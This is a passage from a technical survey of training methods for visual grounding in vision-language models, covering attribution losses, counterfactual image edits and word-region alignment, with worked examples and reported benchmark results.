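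The second loss then acts on the key region. Suppose the model ranks "fork" above "knife", with w = 0.5, and "fork" has a sensitivity of 0.3 to the knife region. If the knife is the key region, the loss is 0.5 × (0.3 − 0.1) = 0.1, and training makes that region count more for "knife" and less for "fork". If the board is the key region, training adjusts the board's influence and does not correct the faulty link between "fork" and the knife region.

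The looser set makes it easier to get annotations for SCR. Wu and Mooney built it from human attention maps, people's written explanations, or just the nouns in the question and answer. Accuracy on VQA-CP rose from 39.7% to 49.2%, 49.5% and 48.5% respectively. The first loss alone reached 47.8%. They also counted how often the model gave a wrong answer that was more sensitive to the key region than the right answer was. This fell from 35.5% of all test questions to about 20% with either attention maps or written explanations.

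### Alignment and unimportant regions

VisFIS, the training method of Ying and colleagues, combines several objectives, two of which act on attributions. The first is alignment, based on the cosine similarity between the human scores e and the model's attribution ẽ:

L_align = −cos(e, ẽ) = −(e · ẽ) / (‖e‖ ‖ẽ‖).

The paper omits the minus sign from this loss. Minimising it as printed would drive the attribution away from the annotation, so an implementation needs −cos or 1 − cos. The experiments evidently used the correct sign, because alignment training raised the rank correlation between attributions and annotations from 0.29 to 0.37.

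The second objective scales the attribution to length one and adds up the absolute scores of the regions that the annotation marks as unimportant:

L_unimportant = Σ |ẽᵢ| / ‖ẽ‖, summed over the unimportant regions i.

The table applies all these losses to the cutting-board case, with the board and the orange as unimportant regions. For the Ross penalty, the sensitivities serve as the gradients. The last column shows what happens if the model relies ten times less on every region.

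| Loss | Original sensitivities (0.1, 0.4, 0.2) | Same values in the human order (0.4, 0.2, 0.1) | Ten times smaller (0.01, 0.04, 0.02) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ross penalty, without λ₁ | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.002 |
| HINT | 0.40 | 0 | 0.04 |
| SCR's first loss, knife alone in the set | 0.40 | 0 | 0.04 |
| SCR's first loss, knife and board in the set | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Alignment, as 1 − cos | 0.47 | 0.02 | 0.47 |
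| Unimportant regions | 1.31 | 0.65 | 1.31 |

A model can therefore reduce the Ross penalty, HINT and SCR's first loss by relying less on the image overall. Only the answer loss discourages this, and only weakly when the model can guess the answer from the question alone. Relying less on the image overall does not reduce the two VisFIS losses, because they depend only on the relative sizes of the scores.

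### The same gains from random regions

Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, tested whether HINT and SCR owed their success to the annotations. They fine-tuned UpDn with the usual human scores, with reversed scores that favoured the irrelevant regions, and with random scores. In one version, they even drew new random scores for every pass through the data. The table gives accuracy on VQA-CP, averaged over five runs:

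| Regions favoured in training | Test: HINT | Test: SCR | Training data: HINT | Training data: SCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant | 48.2% | 49.1% | 73.9% | 75.9% |
| Irrelevant | 48.0% | 49.2% | 71.2% | 75.7% |
| Random, fixed | 48.1% | 49.1% | 72.0% | 70.0% |
| Random, redrawn each time | 48.1% | 49.2% | 71.9% | 69.6% |

UpDn without any of these losses scored 40.1% on the test data and 84.0% on the training data. All eight models gained eight or nine points on the test data, so the choice of regions cannot explain the gain.

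Shrestha and colleagues argue that the losses work by disrupting what the model has memorised about typical answers. In VQA-CP, "no" is more common than "yes" in the training set, and the reverse is true in the test set, so anything that weakens the model's bias towards "no" will raise the test score. Accuracy on yes/no questions rose from 41.1% to between 65% and 75%, while accuracy on open questions went from 47.2% to between 45% and 48%. The original HINT and SCR papers also report most of their gains on yes/no questions.

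To test this explanation, the researchers replaced HINT and SCR with a penalty that uses no regions and pushes the scores of all answers, including the right one, toward zero. With this penalty applied to a fixed 1% of the training questions, the model reached 48.9% accuracy on the test. On VQA v2, where the typical answers stay the same, HINT and SCR with the relevant regions lowered accuracy from 64.4% to 61.3%. Better grounding should have helped on both datasets.

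Shrestha and colleagues also measured grounding directly, counting a correct answer as improperly grounded if the region it was most sensitive to was not among the three most relevant. After training with HINT on the relevant regions, 70.24% of the correct answers were improperly grounded, compared with 80.22% after SCR. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the HINT figure uses human attention maps and the SCR figure uses written explanations.

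The other versions did worse on this measure, so the human annotations improved grounding somewhat. With 36 regions, choosing one at random would give about 92%. The measure also relies on input gradients, which did poorly in some of the deletion tests on UpDn, and it may miss regions that the model used. The original claim about accuracy still doesn't hold, because models trained on irrelevant regions gained just as much.

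### What alignment achieved on clean data

The random-region experiment covered two losses on photographs with rough annotations. Ying and colleagues repeated the comparison on CLEVR-XAI, where the masks are exact. Alignment alone raised UpDn's out-of-distribution accuracy from 36.8% to 41.6%. Accuracy on familiar answer patterns also rose slightly, from 71.4% to 72.0%. HINT reached 38.0% out of distribution and SCR 37.3%, but neither was reliably better than ordinary training.

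Part of the difference between alignment and HINT may come from the attribution method. For the alignment result, Ying and colleagues averaged gradients along the path from a blanked input to the real one, whereas HINT used only the gradient at the real input. When they tried alignment with both methods, averaged gradients gave 71.8% on development data and plain gradients gave 71.0%.

The full VisFIS method scored 43.8% out of distribution. They also trained it with random annotations for one objective at a time. Random annotations for alignment lowered the score to 39.6%. Using them for the penalty on unimportant regions gave 44.2%, so the penalty's contribution does not seem to depend on penalising the right regions. Alignment passes the test that HINT and SCR failed, at least on computer-rendered shapes.

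Even alignment had mixed results when regions were missing. When the model received only the relevant regions, its accuracy rose from 48.8% to 61.2%. But when it received only the irrelevant ones, its average confidence rose from 55% to 64%, when it should have fallen. The penalty on unimportant regions raised that confidence to 71%. A possible reason is that this penalty scored each region separately, while the test supplied all the irrelevant regions together. Lowering each region's individual score can still leave the model relying on a combination of them.

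### When the annotation points to the wrong object

Reich and Schultz (2024) argue in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA* that attribution losses often receive bad targets on photographs. In their experiments with GQA, the detector output contained all the relevant information for only 30% of the training questions. For the rest, the detector had missed or misnamed at least one relevant object, so no attribution loss could teach the model to use that object.

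The usual way of matching annotations to regions causes further errors because it considers only position. Suppose the detector misses the knife, but its box for the orange overlaps heavily with the knife's true position. The orange then counts as relevant, and the loss trains the model to rely on the orange for questions about the knife, which is the fault the loss was meant to remove. Matching by position gave an average of 5.4 relevant regions per question. When Reich and Schultz also required the right name and attributes, the average fell to only 2.6.

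To test the losses with good targets, they inserted the missing information into the training input and used the stricter matching. The table shows out-of-distribution accuracy on questions for which the detector had supplied everything relevant. The models received ordinary detector output in all these tests.

| Loss | UpDn, usual training | UpDn, corrected training | LXMERT, usual training | LXMERT, corrected training |
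|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer loss only | 55.9% | 62.5% | 64.2% | 69.9% |
| With attention alignment | 55.3% | 66.2% | not tested | not tested |
| With HINT | 54.8% | 64.2% | 62.0% | 67.7% |
| With SCR | 56.1% | 64.3% | 64.6% | 70.0% |

The argument holds for UpDn. None of the three losses made much difference with the usual targets, but with corrected targets they added 1.6 to 3.6 points. Attention alignment also raised the share of well-grounded answers, measured with FPVG on familiar answer patterns, from 32.2% to 35.8%. It did best of the three losses and needs the least computation, although Selvaraju and colleagues had found it ineffective.

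Correcting the input helped more than any of these losses. It added 6.6 points for UpDn and 5.7 for LXMERT with the answer loss alone. A project with a limited annotation budget would probably gain more from repairing the detector's output than from adding an attribution loss.

The results for LXMERT are less encouraging. HINT lowered its accuracy by about two points in both settings, and SCR changed almost nothing. The weight of the loss may partly explain this. When Ying and colleagues tuned HINT and SCR for LXMERT on CLEVR-XAI, they chose a weight of one millionth, compared with one thousandth for UpDn. If Reich and Schultz used similar settings, SCR may have had almost no influence on training. But the full VisFIS method with corrected training raised LXMERT's accuracy to 72.7%.

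Reich and Schultz also found no consistent gain on VQA-HAT. Its questions require more common sense, and the annotations available for correcting its input cover only 80 kinds of object and no attributes. They recommend GQA for this kind of analysis. Their models used symbolic regions, so the same corrections would not work directly on an ordinary LXMERT.

### Attributions as rewards in newer models

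*Saliency-R1* (Gong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to generative models by using the attribution as a reward in reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-VL generates eight responses to each question, and each response receives a score. Training then makes the responses with above-average scores more likely. This avoids second derivatives because training computes the attribution without differentiating it.

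The reward is the sum of one point for a correct answer, one point for the required format, and the share of the attribution that falls inside a human-drawn box. The attribution method sums each visual token's direct contributions to a word's score and traces contributions to the answer through the words of the reasoning. It reuses values the model has already computed.

Gong and colleagues acknowledge that gradients or deletions might give a more faithful map, but they chose a faster method. They cite research in which indirect contributions were minor. But when Neo and colleagues blocked LLaVA's final position from attending to an object, most answers stayed the same, which suggests that indirect routes can matter a lot. A reward based mainly on direct contributions may therefore miss some of the model's reliance on the orange.

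Berger, Chechik and Dalal (2026), in *Look Where You Say You're Looking*, compared such rewards on Qwen3-VL-8B across 25 benchmarks. Their version of Saliency-R1 averaged 63.6%, compared with 63.5% for a control model trained the same way but without an attention reward, so the human boxes added almost nothing on this measure.

Their own method, Self-Saliency, averaged 64.3%. It uses a separate model to locate the objects mentioned in each step of the model's reasoning, then rewards attention to those places. As a counterpart to the random-region test, the researchers steered attention toward the centre of the image, where relevant objects tend to be. This did not improve on the baselines, so the small gain seems to depend on the content of the regions.

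But the training changed the model's attention very little. Berger and colleagues gave the model the same reasoning texts before and after training. In the two attention heads that determined the reward, the share of attention on the described regions stayed at 46.2%. Across all the heads in that layer, it rose from 61.2% to 62.1%. The model's own reasoning changed more. It became about a third shorter and referred to larger parts of the image. The model had mostly learned to write about regions it already attended to. If it attends to the orange, it can increase this reward by mentioning the orange, without getting better at finding the knife.

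## Training on images with objects removed or swapped

An attribution loss depends on a measurement that may be wrong. Other methods instead edit the image and train the model to respond correctly to the edit. The model's answer to a question about the knife in the kitchen photograph should stay the same when the orange is removed, but its confidence in that answer should fall when the knife is removed.

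### Losses for sufficiency, uncertainty and invariance

Ying and colleagues turned these reactions into three losses. Suppose the question is "What is on the cutting board?", the right answer is "knife", and the annotation marks the knife and the board as relevant. The researchers hide a region by replacing its vector with one in which every number is −1. From one photograph they can then make three inputs. The input x_rel shows only the relevant regions, x_irr shows only the irrelevant ones, and x_mix shows the relevant regions plus a random selection of the others. If f(x) lists the probabilities that the model gives to the N possible answers, the losses are

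L_suff = −log f(x_rel)[right answer]
L_unc = KL(uniform, f(x_irr)) = Σₐ (1/N) log [ (1/N) / f(x_irr)[a] ]
L_inv = KL(f(x_rel), f(x_mix)).

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ, and is zero when they are equal. The sufficiency loss is low if the model can still answer "knife" from the knife and the board. The uncertainty loss is low if the model spreads its probability evenly when both are hidden. The invariance loss is low if adding the orange or the bowl does not change the model's prediction.

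Suppose a model with four possible answers gives "knife" a probability of 0.7 from the relevant regions alone. The sufficiency loss is then 0.36. If the model still gives "knife" 0.7 and the other answers 0.1 each when those regions are hidden, the uncertainty loss is 0.43. The uncertainty loss reaches zero when every answer has a probability of 0.25.

An even spread of probability over all answers is the wrong target for some questions. When the knife is hidden, the best answer to "Is there a knife?" depends on what the hidden region represents. If it represents a removed object, the answer is "no", but if it represents a covered part of the photograph, the image doesn't show whether there is a knife. Even then, the model should divide its probability between "yes" and "no", whereas the uncertainty loss pushes it to give "tennis" the same probability as either.

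The invariance loss did not help in practice. On its own, it lowered UpDn's out-of-distribution accuracy on CLEVR-XAI from 36.8% to 35.9%, whereas the penalty on attributions to unimportant regions raised it to 38.9%. Ying and colleagues therefore used that penalty in the full method, together with the alignment loss:

L_VisFIS = λ₁L_answer + λ₂L_suff + λ₃L_unc + λ₄L_align + λ₅L_unimportant.

### How much VisFIS improved accuracy

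Ying and colleagues tested VisFIS on CLEVR-XAI, GQA and VQA-HAT. They grouped each dataset's questions by their first few words, then divided each group between two sides, choosing at random which side got 80% and which got 20%. One side supplied the training data and a test set with familiar answer patterns, and the other supplied the out-of-distribution test set. They trained UpDn on all three datasets but LXMERT only on CLEVR-XAI, because LXMERT's pretraining had included the other two.

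One control model was trained with VisFIS on random annotations. The other was trained to give the right answer while randomly chosen regions were hidden, which needs no annotations. The table shows out-of-distribution accuracy. The VQA-HAT figures exclude yes/no and counting questions.

| Model and dataset | Answer loss only | Random regions hidden | VisFIS | VisFIS with random annotations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
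| UpDn, CLEVR-XAI | 36.80% | 39.08% | 43.78% | 33.28% |
| UpDn, GQA | 31.80% | 31.65% | 34.88% | 29.93% |
| UpDn, VQA-HAT | 28.76% | 29.34% | 31.21% | 27.51% |
| LXMERT, CLEVR-XAI | 73.76% | 73.52% | 74.83% | 71.81% |

VisFIS improved every out-of-distribution result and raised accuracy on familiar answer patterns by 0.5 to 3 points. Every model did worse when trained with random annotations than with ordinary training. The gains therefore came from the annotations, unlike those from HINT and SCR, and this was true for both photographs and rendered shapes.

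The sufficiency loss depends most on correct annotations. When Ying and colleagues randomised the annotations for that loss alone, UpDn scored 36.7% on CLEVR-XAI, no better than with ordinary training. It still scored 41.9% when they randomised the annotations for the uncertainty loss alone.

The gain of seven points on CLEVR-XAI may be unusually large. On three other random splits of the same dataset, VisFIS added 2.4, 2.6 and 3.4 points. Ordinary training scored between 50% and 59% on those splits, so the original split was exceptionally hard.

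### Why LXMERT gained so little

On the original split, VisFIS added 7.0 points to UpDn and 1.1 to LXMERT. LXMERT had fewer errors to correct, but this explains only part of the difference, because VisFIS removed 11% of UpDn's errors and 4% of LXMERT's.

LXMERT also seems to have depended less than UpDn on typical answers. With ordinary training, UpDn lost 35 points when the answer patterns changed, while LXMERT lost 13. LXMERT's pretraining had also already included images with regions blanked out. Hiding random regions raised UpDn's accuracy by 2.3 points but lowered LXMERT's by 0.2, which suggests that LXMERT had little more to learn from missing regions alone.

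The loss weights also favoured UpDn. Ying and colleagues chose the weights of the sufficiency and uncertainty losses on UpDn and reused them for LXMERT. They tuned the weight of the alignment loss separately for each model, choosing 1 for UpDn and one millionth for LXMERT. LXMERT therefore trained almost without the alignment loss, which was the most useful single loss for UpDn. As a result, the experiment provides little evidence about how a well-tuned version could affect a pretrained model.

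When Reich and Schultz applied VisFIS to their smaller LXMERT, using ordinary detector output from GQA photographs, out-of-distribution accuracy fell from 51.8% to 47.4%. The sufficiency loss may have caused this drop, because an annotation matched to the wrong box would train the model to answer "knife" from the orange alone.

### When the model learns to recognise the edit

A model can also satisfy these losses without improving its grounding. Since every hidden region has the same vector, the model can detect that someone has edited the input and react to that. The results for single losses suggest that UpDn did this on CLEVR-XAI:

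| Losses added to the answer loss | Accuracy with only the relevant regions | Average confidence with only the irrelevant regions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 55.2% |
| Sufficiency | 76.9% | 81.4% |
| Uncertainty | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Sufficiency and uncertainty | 77.8% | 41.7% |
| Full VisFIS | 76.7% | 43.6% |

With the uncertainty loss alone, the model became uncertain even when the relevant regions were still visible, while training with only the sufficiency loss made it more confident even when they were hidden. In each case, it had apparently learned to react the same way no matter which regions were hidden. A single reaction can't satisfy both losses, because some edited inputs require a confident answer and others an uncertain one, so a model trained with both has to depend on which regions are missing. Even so, its confidence without the relevant regions remained above 40%.

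The choice of replacement vector also affects accuracy. With the sufficiency and alignment losses, a vector of −1s gave 70.7% accuracy on development data, a vector taken from another region gave 69.3%, and zeros gave 68.6%. Shuffling the numbers among the hidden regions gave 46.1%. These differences are a reason to tune the replacement before attributing a poor result to the loss.

### Swapping irrelevant objects

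Swapping an object leaves no blank that the model could detect. *SwapMix* (Gupta, Li and colleagues, 2022) replaces the vector of an irrelevant object with that of a real object from elsewhere in the dataset, both to diagnose models and to train them.

The diagnosis swaps each irrelevant object up to twenty times, one swap at a time. Ten swaps replace it with an object of a similar class, such as a car for a bus. The other ten keep the class and change the attributes, such as a yellow bus for a red one. In one example, where the question was about the colour of someone's shorts, swapping a blue signboard in the background for a green one changed the model's answer from "grey" to "green".

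Two measures summarise the results. Context reliance is the share of correctly answered questions for which at least one swap changes the answer. Effective accuracy is the share of all questions for which the answer is correct and no swap changes it.

For training, SwapMix swaps each irrelevant object with a probability of one half whenever the image comes up, and keeps the original answer as the target. This is the invariance idea again, but with realistic replacements. Gupta and colleagues tested it on GQA with LXMERT and with MCAN, an attention model without large-scale pretraining:

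| Model | Accuracy | Context reliance | Effective accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LXMERT | 83.78% | 10.10% | 75.32% |
| LXMERT trained with SwapMix | 83.72% | 7.31% | 77.60% |
| MCAN | 70.55% | 45.05% | 38.77% |
| MCAN trained with SwapMix | 61.04% | 26.94% | 44.61% |

LXMERT became less dependent on irrelevant objects with almost no loss of accuracy. MCAN's dependence fell further, but its accuracy dropped by 9.5 points, probably because many of its correct answers had depended on the surroundings.

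Gupta and colleagues advise caution about LXMERT's figures because its pretraining data included the test photographs. When they gave both models the annotated names and attributes of objects instead of detector vectors, context reliance was 18.9% for LXMERT and 16.4% for MCAN. Much of LXMERT's apparent robustness may therefore come from pretraining on the test photographs.

SwapMix also has no counterpart to the uncertainty loss. A model that ignored the photograph would have a context reliance of zero, and only the ordinary answer loss would penalise it during training.

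The swaps can also make the target answer wrong. Suppose a photograph shows a fork but no knife, and the question is "Is there a knife?" SwapMix treats the fork as irrelevant and may swap it for a similar object, such as a knife, while keeping "no" as the right answer. This would train the model to ignore the knife. Gupta and colleagues describe no check against this.

### Removing the evidence without human annotations

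Few datasets record which objects matter for each question. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2020), in *Counterfactual Samples Synthesizing for Robust Visual Question Answering*, estimate this during training. Their method, CSS, works as follows:

1. It selects objects whose detected names resemble the nouns in the question and answer.
2. It ranks them by the gradient of the right answer's probability, as HINT does.
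3. It takes the top objects until they account for more than 65% of the total, after exponentiating the scores. These are the critical objects.
4. It runs the model on the critical objects alone. If a right answer is among the top predictions, that answer no longer counts as right for the image without them.
5. It trains the model on the image without the critical objects, using the new target.

If the model answers "knife" from the critical objects, the target for the rest of the image is "not knife". UpDn scores each answer separately, so the target can be zero for every answer instead of being spread evenly across them. CSS also edits questions in the same way, by hiding the most influential word.

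On VQA-CP v2, CSS raised UpDn's accuracy only from 39.7% to 41.2%. It raised accuracy more, from 52.5% to 59.0%, when UpDn was trained with LMH, a method that pairs it with a question-only model so that UpDn learns mainly from questions the other model can't answer. On the ordinary VQA v2 data, adding CSS to LMH lowered accuracy from 61.6% to 59.9%.

Better grounding probably doesn't explain most of this gain. LMH's accuracy rose from 69.8% to 84.4% on yes/no questions, but only from 45.5% to 48.2% on open questions. HINT and SCR had shown a similar pattern, and random regions worked just as well for them. Editing only the questions, which teaches the model nothing about regions, raised LMH's overall accuracy to 56.7%.

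Chen and colleagues measured whether the most influential object was related to the question and answer. Their score rose from 29.7% for LMH to 33.4% with CSS, but only to 30.2% when they edited images and left the questions alone. The score is not an independent check, because it relies on the same word similarities that CSS uses to select objects.

A follow-up, *Counterfactual Samples Synthesizing and Training for Robust Visual Question Answering* (2021), deals with evidence that remains in overlapping boxes. When its method removes a critical object, it also removes every box that overlaps the object by at least 60%. This removes duplicate boxes of the knife, but not the much larger table box with the knife inside it. The method also replaces the all-or-nothing target with a gradual one. If the model gives "knife" a probability of 0.7 from the critical objects alone, the target for "knife"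 without them is 0.3.

On GQA-OOD, the follow-up skips the first step and selects the critical objects using gradients alone. This is risky when the model has learned a wrong association. If the model relies on the orange to answer "knife", the method may remove the orange and mark "knife" as wrong while the knife is still in the picture.

The follow-up also applies the method to LXMERT, but keeps LXMERT's pretrained weights fixed and trains only the layers on top. Those layers can learn to use LXMERT's output differently, but they can't correct LXMERT's own link between "knife" and the orange.

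### Restoring the missing object

Reich and Schultz corrected their training inputs with a method called information infusion, which makes sure the relevant object is always present rather than removing it. For each training question, the software compares the detector's output with GQA's scene graph. If a question is about a knife and the detector found it but named it "spoon", infusion corrects the name. If the detector missed the knife, infusion adds a region for it. Everything else, including the test inputs, stays as the detector left it.

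Keeping the edit small limits the loss of accuracy. When Reich and Schultz replaced the detector's entire output with annotated objects during training, LXMERT's accuracy on familiar answer patterns fell from 67.8% to 58.2%, presumably because the test inputs then looked too different from the training inputs. With infusion, which makes a smaller edit, accuracy was 65.0%.

That is still a loss of almost three points, and it came from questions for which the detector had missed something. Judging from the group sizes, accuracy on those questions fell from about 63% to 58%, while accuracy on questions with complete information rose from 80.3% to 82.8%. A model that always has the evidence during training gets less practice at guessing. That is desirable in a better-grounded model, but it lowers the benchmark score.

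Infusion raised LXMERT's accuracy on the full out-of-distribution test only slightly, from 51.8% to 52.7%. It had a clearer effect on grounding, as the share of out-of-distribution questions with complete information that FPVG classed as well grounded rose from 25.7% to 33.1%. In a later study, Reich and Schultz got far larger accuracy gains on a test that changes the object a question asks about.

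Infusion also allowed VisFIS to raise LXMERT's out-of-distribution accuracy from 52.7% to 53.3% when annotations had to match both the position and the content of a region. When the annotations had to match only the position, VisFIS lowered accuracy to 51.4%. For a pretrained model, it seems better to leave VisFIS out than to use it with unreliable annotations.

The model may also be able to recognise infused regions by their attributes. A detected object's attributes enter the model as an average over all the attributes the detector assigned to it, from up to 39 categories. An infused object has only the attributes that people annotated. The model could learn to use the region with these cleaner attributes, but this clue would be missing at test time.

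### Removing objects from the photograph itself

All these methods edit region vectors, whereas Kim, Koepke and colleagues (2023) edited the pixels in *Exposing and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Cross-Modal Retrieval*. They studied models that find the best caption for an image, such as CLIP, which scores how well an image and a text match. When they removed a frisbee from a photograph of dogs, CLIP still chose a caption about dogs sharing a frisbee. CLIP evidently associated the word "frisbee" with the dogs, much as a model may associate "knife" with fruit.

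To make training data, Kim and colleagues removed all objects of one class from a photograph and used an inpainting model to fill the gaps with plausible background. They then cut the matching phrase from the caption, so "Two dogs fighting over a frisbee" became "Two dogs fighting over". They skipped images where the removal would have erased 70% or more of the picture or too much of another object.

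Their test also uses edited images. A retrieved caption counts as correct if it mentions objects that are still in the image and none that the researchers removed. On COCO, a large collection of captioned photographs, CLIP's score for its first choice rose from 59.8% after ordinary fine-tuning to 70.1% with the edited pairs, and BLIP's rose from 65.3% to 71.6%. Ordinary retrieval hardly changed. On the smaller Flickr30k dataset, CLIP gained only 1.2 points over ordinary fine-tuning. BLIP gained 4.2 points but did no better than it had before any fine-tuning.

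In one variant, Kim and colleagues wrote the new captions from templates such as "A photo of person and dog". CLIP's score for its first choice rose further, to 73.8%, but the model now tended to retrieve the same captions for many different images. The researchers suspect that it had learned to match the template's format to edited images.

The inpainting itself seems less of a problem. CLIP also improved when the training images had a blurred, black or evenly coloured patch where the object had been, scoring between 67.9% and 69.1% on the inpainted test images. At least 8 of the 10 points gained therefore did not require the model to recognise traces of inpainting.

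Because this method edits pixels, it also suits models without a detector. LLaVA, for example, uses CLIP's vision encoder instead of a detector, though a better CLIP doesn't necessarily make LLaVA's answers better grounded. The uncertainty loss is harder to transfer because a model that generates free text has no fixed list of answers to spread probability over. Edited images can instead provide pairs of better and worse responses for preference training.

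### Choosing an edit

| Method | Annotations needed | Extra cost | How a model could spot the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| VisFIS | Relevant regions for each question | Two more inputs per question, and second derivatives for the attribution losses | All hidden regions have the same vector |
| SwapMix | Relevant objects for each question, with classes and attributes | 40% more training time | The new object may not fit the scene |
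| CSS | None beyond the detector's labels | Two more runs per question, and gradients to choose the objects | Objects or words are missing |
| Information infusion | Scene graphs, and relevant objects for each question | One correction of the training data | Added objects have unusually clean attributes |
| Inpainting with shortened captions | Object boxes, and a way to match classes with phrases | One round of image generation | Traces of inpainting, or incomplete sentences |

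For a model such as LXMERT on data with scene graphs, infusion is the first choice, because the other edits can do harm when the relevant object is missing from the input. Of these methods, only CSS can be applied directly without annotations, but its accuracy gains are weak evidence of better grounding.

Whatever the training method, the test should use a different edit from the one used in training. Ying and colleagues hid regions with the same vector of −1s in training and testing, so some of the improvement when the model sees only the relevant regions may come from having trained on that vector. Testing the same model with average vectors or swapped objects would show how much of the improvement remains.

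## Training the link between a word and its region directly

Some losses directly train the link between a word and the region it names. They penalise the model for tying the word "knife" to the orange, whatever the question and whether or not the answer is right. Losses on edited images, by contrast, specify only how an answer should change.

### What a mismatched sentence can teach

In one of LXMERT's pretraining tasks, the model decides whether a sentence belongs to the image or comes from another one. The label applies to the whole sentence, so it doesn't show which word goes with which region. If the kitchen photograph is paired with "A man rides a wave", the label is "mismatch", but it doesn't identify the wrong word, and the model can reject the sentence because of "wave" alone. With a matching sentence such as "A knife lies beside an orange", the model could tie "knife" to the orange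 and "orange" to the knife and still answer correctly.

Random sentences are also too easy to reject as mismatches. Tan and Bansal note that a sentence from another image will very rarely fit by chance, so the mismatch labels are almost always correct. But once the model gives such a sentence a 1% chance of matching, the loss is −log 0.99, or about 0.01, which leaves almost no training signal.

A near-miss negative changes a single word in a correct caption, such as "A fork lies beside an orange" for an image of a knife beside an orange. The model can reject the sentence only by detecting that "fork" doesn't match the image, but the label doesn't give the knife's location.

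Contrastive losses make the comparison between single words and regions. If x is the vector of a region, t the vector of the right word and φ their cosine similarity, a common form is

L = −log [ exp(φ(x, t)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(φ(x, tⱼ)/τ) ],

where the sum covers the right word and all the negatives, and the temperature τ sets how much small differences count. Suppose the knife region has a similarity of 0.5 to "knife", and τ is 0.1. If the only negative is "surfboard", with a similarity of 0, the loss is 0.007. If it is "fork", with a similarity of 0.4, the loss is 0.313, more than forty times as large.

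The near miss must be a wrong description of the region, however. If the negative is "blade", training pushes the region away from a word that describes it correctly, and software that looks for similar words will pick many such negatives. The formula also assumes the region showing the knife is known.

### Supervised alignment in an LXMERT-style model

Kervadec, Antipov and colleagues (2019), in *Weak Supervision helps Emergence of Word-Object Alignment and improves Vision-Language Tasks*, obtained this information from existing annotations. They trained a model with the same layers as LXMERT and similar pretraining tasks, and added a small module that predicts which regions each word refers to. The module projects the final vectors of words and regions into a common space, giving ŝᵢ for word i and ôⱼ for region j, and scores each pair:

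Aᵢⱼ = (ŝᵢ · ôⱼ) / √d,

where d is the length of the vectors. For each word, it keeps the three highest scores and turns them into probabilities. The loss is the KL divergence between a target distribution and these probabilities. (Taken literally, the divergence is infinite if the target includes a region outside the top three, so an implementation has to restrict or smooth one of the distributions.)

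The target takes account of the detector's errors by combining two criteria. One is the overlap between each detected box and the annotated box. The other is the similarity in meaning between the word and the detector's label, with three quarters of the weight on the object's class and one quarter on its attribute. Each criterion is scaled to add up to one across the regions, and the target is their average. Here is an invented case with three regions:

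| Detected region | Overlap with the annotated knife | Similarity of its label to "knife" | Target for "knife" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Knife" | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.53 |
| "Orange" | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.32 |
| "Cutting board" | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.15 |

Position alone would have favoured the orange, which is the matching error that Reich and Schultz later described. The labels correct that error here, but they can't if the detector misses the knife. The target values must still add up to one, so without the first row the orange gets 0.62 and the board 0.38. Training would then teach the model to associate "knife" mostly with the orange.

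GQA provides boxes for its answers and for important words in its questions, but it made up only 12% of the training data. Kervadec and colleagues therefore added region descriptions from Visual Genome, a collection of densely annotated photographs, and joined up to three of them into one sentence. About 6 million of the 9.18 million image-sentence pairs had some alignment annotation.

The alignment loss raised accuracy on GQA from 54.9% to 60.5%. Consistency, which measures whether a model also gets related questions right, rose from 79.5% to 89.7%. Accuracy on NLVR2 rose from 74.5% to 75.5%. The gains were similar on the balanced and unbalanced parts of the test, so the improvement doesn't seem to come from biases in the data.

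The gain on GQA looks less impressive next to the published LXMERT, which scored 60.3% without the alignment loss. LXMERT had been fine-tuned on GQA, whereas Kervadec and colleagues used their model straight after pretraining. On NLVR2 they fine-tuned both versions, and the alignment loss added only one point. The alignment loss may therefore have taught the model much of what it would have learned from fine-tuning on GQA. GQA's annotations also mark the region that contains the answer, which is useful even if the links for the other words do not improve.

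Some evidence suggests that the loss also affected parts of the model outside the added module. Kervadec and colleagues examined attention in the fourth of the five cross-modality layers, which the loss does not supervise directly. All words attended to roughly the same objects in the model trained without the loss, but they attended more to the objects they named when the loss was added. The researchers caution that a model could represent these links in another layer, so a diffuse attention map in one layer does not prove that the links are missing.

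### Moving a heatmap into the box

Another approach leaves the model's architecture alone and trains its heatmap for a phrase. *Improving Visual Grounding by Encouraging Consistent Gradient-based Explanations* (2022) introduced Attention Mask Consistency (AMC), which applies this idea to Grad-CAM maps from models that match images with text. Unlike the attribution losses for question answering, AMC uses the map for a phrase such as "the knife", so there is no answer to explain. It combines two margin losses:

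L_mean = max(0, mean outside the box − mean inside + δ₁)
L_max = max(0, highest value outside − highest value inside + δ₂).

Suppose a map for "knife" has four cells. The two inside the knife's box have values of 0.5 and 0.1, and the two outside have values of 0.4 and 0.02. The means are 0.30 inside and 0.21 outside. If both margins are 0.2, the loss comparing the means is 0.11 and the loss comparing the maximums is 0.10. Once the mean and maximum inside the box exceed those outside by 0.2, both losses are zero and no longer change the map. One cell inside the box can therefore keep a low value, which is sensible if it shows the cutting board under the knife.

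AMC located phrases better than earlier methods that used a vision-language model to choose among a detector's boxes. The comparison used the pointing game, which counts a map as correct if its highest point lies inside the annotated box. L_max trains the model to do nearly the same thing, so a high score shows that the training worked on new images, but not that the model uses the knife when it answers questions.

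SelfEQ reduces the need for boxes. A language model writes a paraphrase of each phrase, and training encourages the phrase and its paraphrase to highlight the same place. This can improve the maps and extend them to a larger vocabulary. But agreement does not guarantee that the place is right. If "knife" and "blade" both highlight the orange, comparing them does not reveal the error.

### Giving visual tokens word labels

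Generative models have no detected regions to align, so *SEA* (Yin, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) applied a contrastive loss to the visual tokens of LLaVA-1.5. The loss trained the adapter, which produces these tokens from the vision encoder's output. LLaVA normally trains the adapter only through the words that the language model predicts, which don't directly indicate what each token should represent. In one of the paper's examples, the closest word to a token from a red area was "referendum", and the model failed to name the colour. After training with SEA, the closest word was "red" and the model answered correctly.

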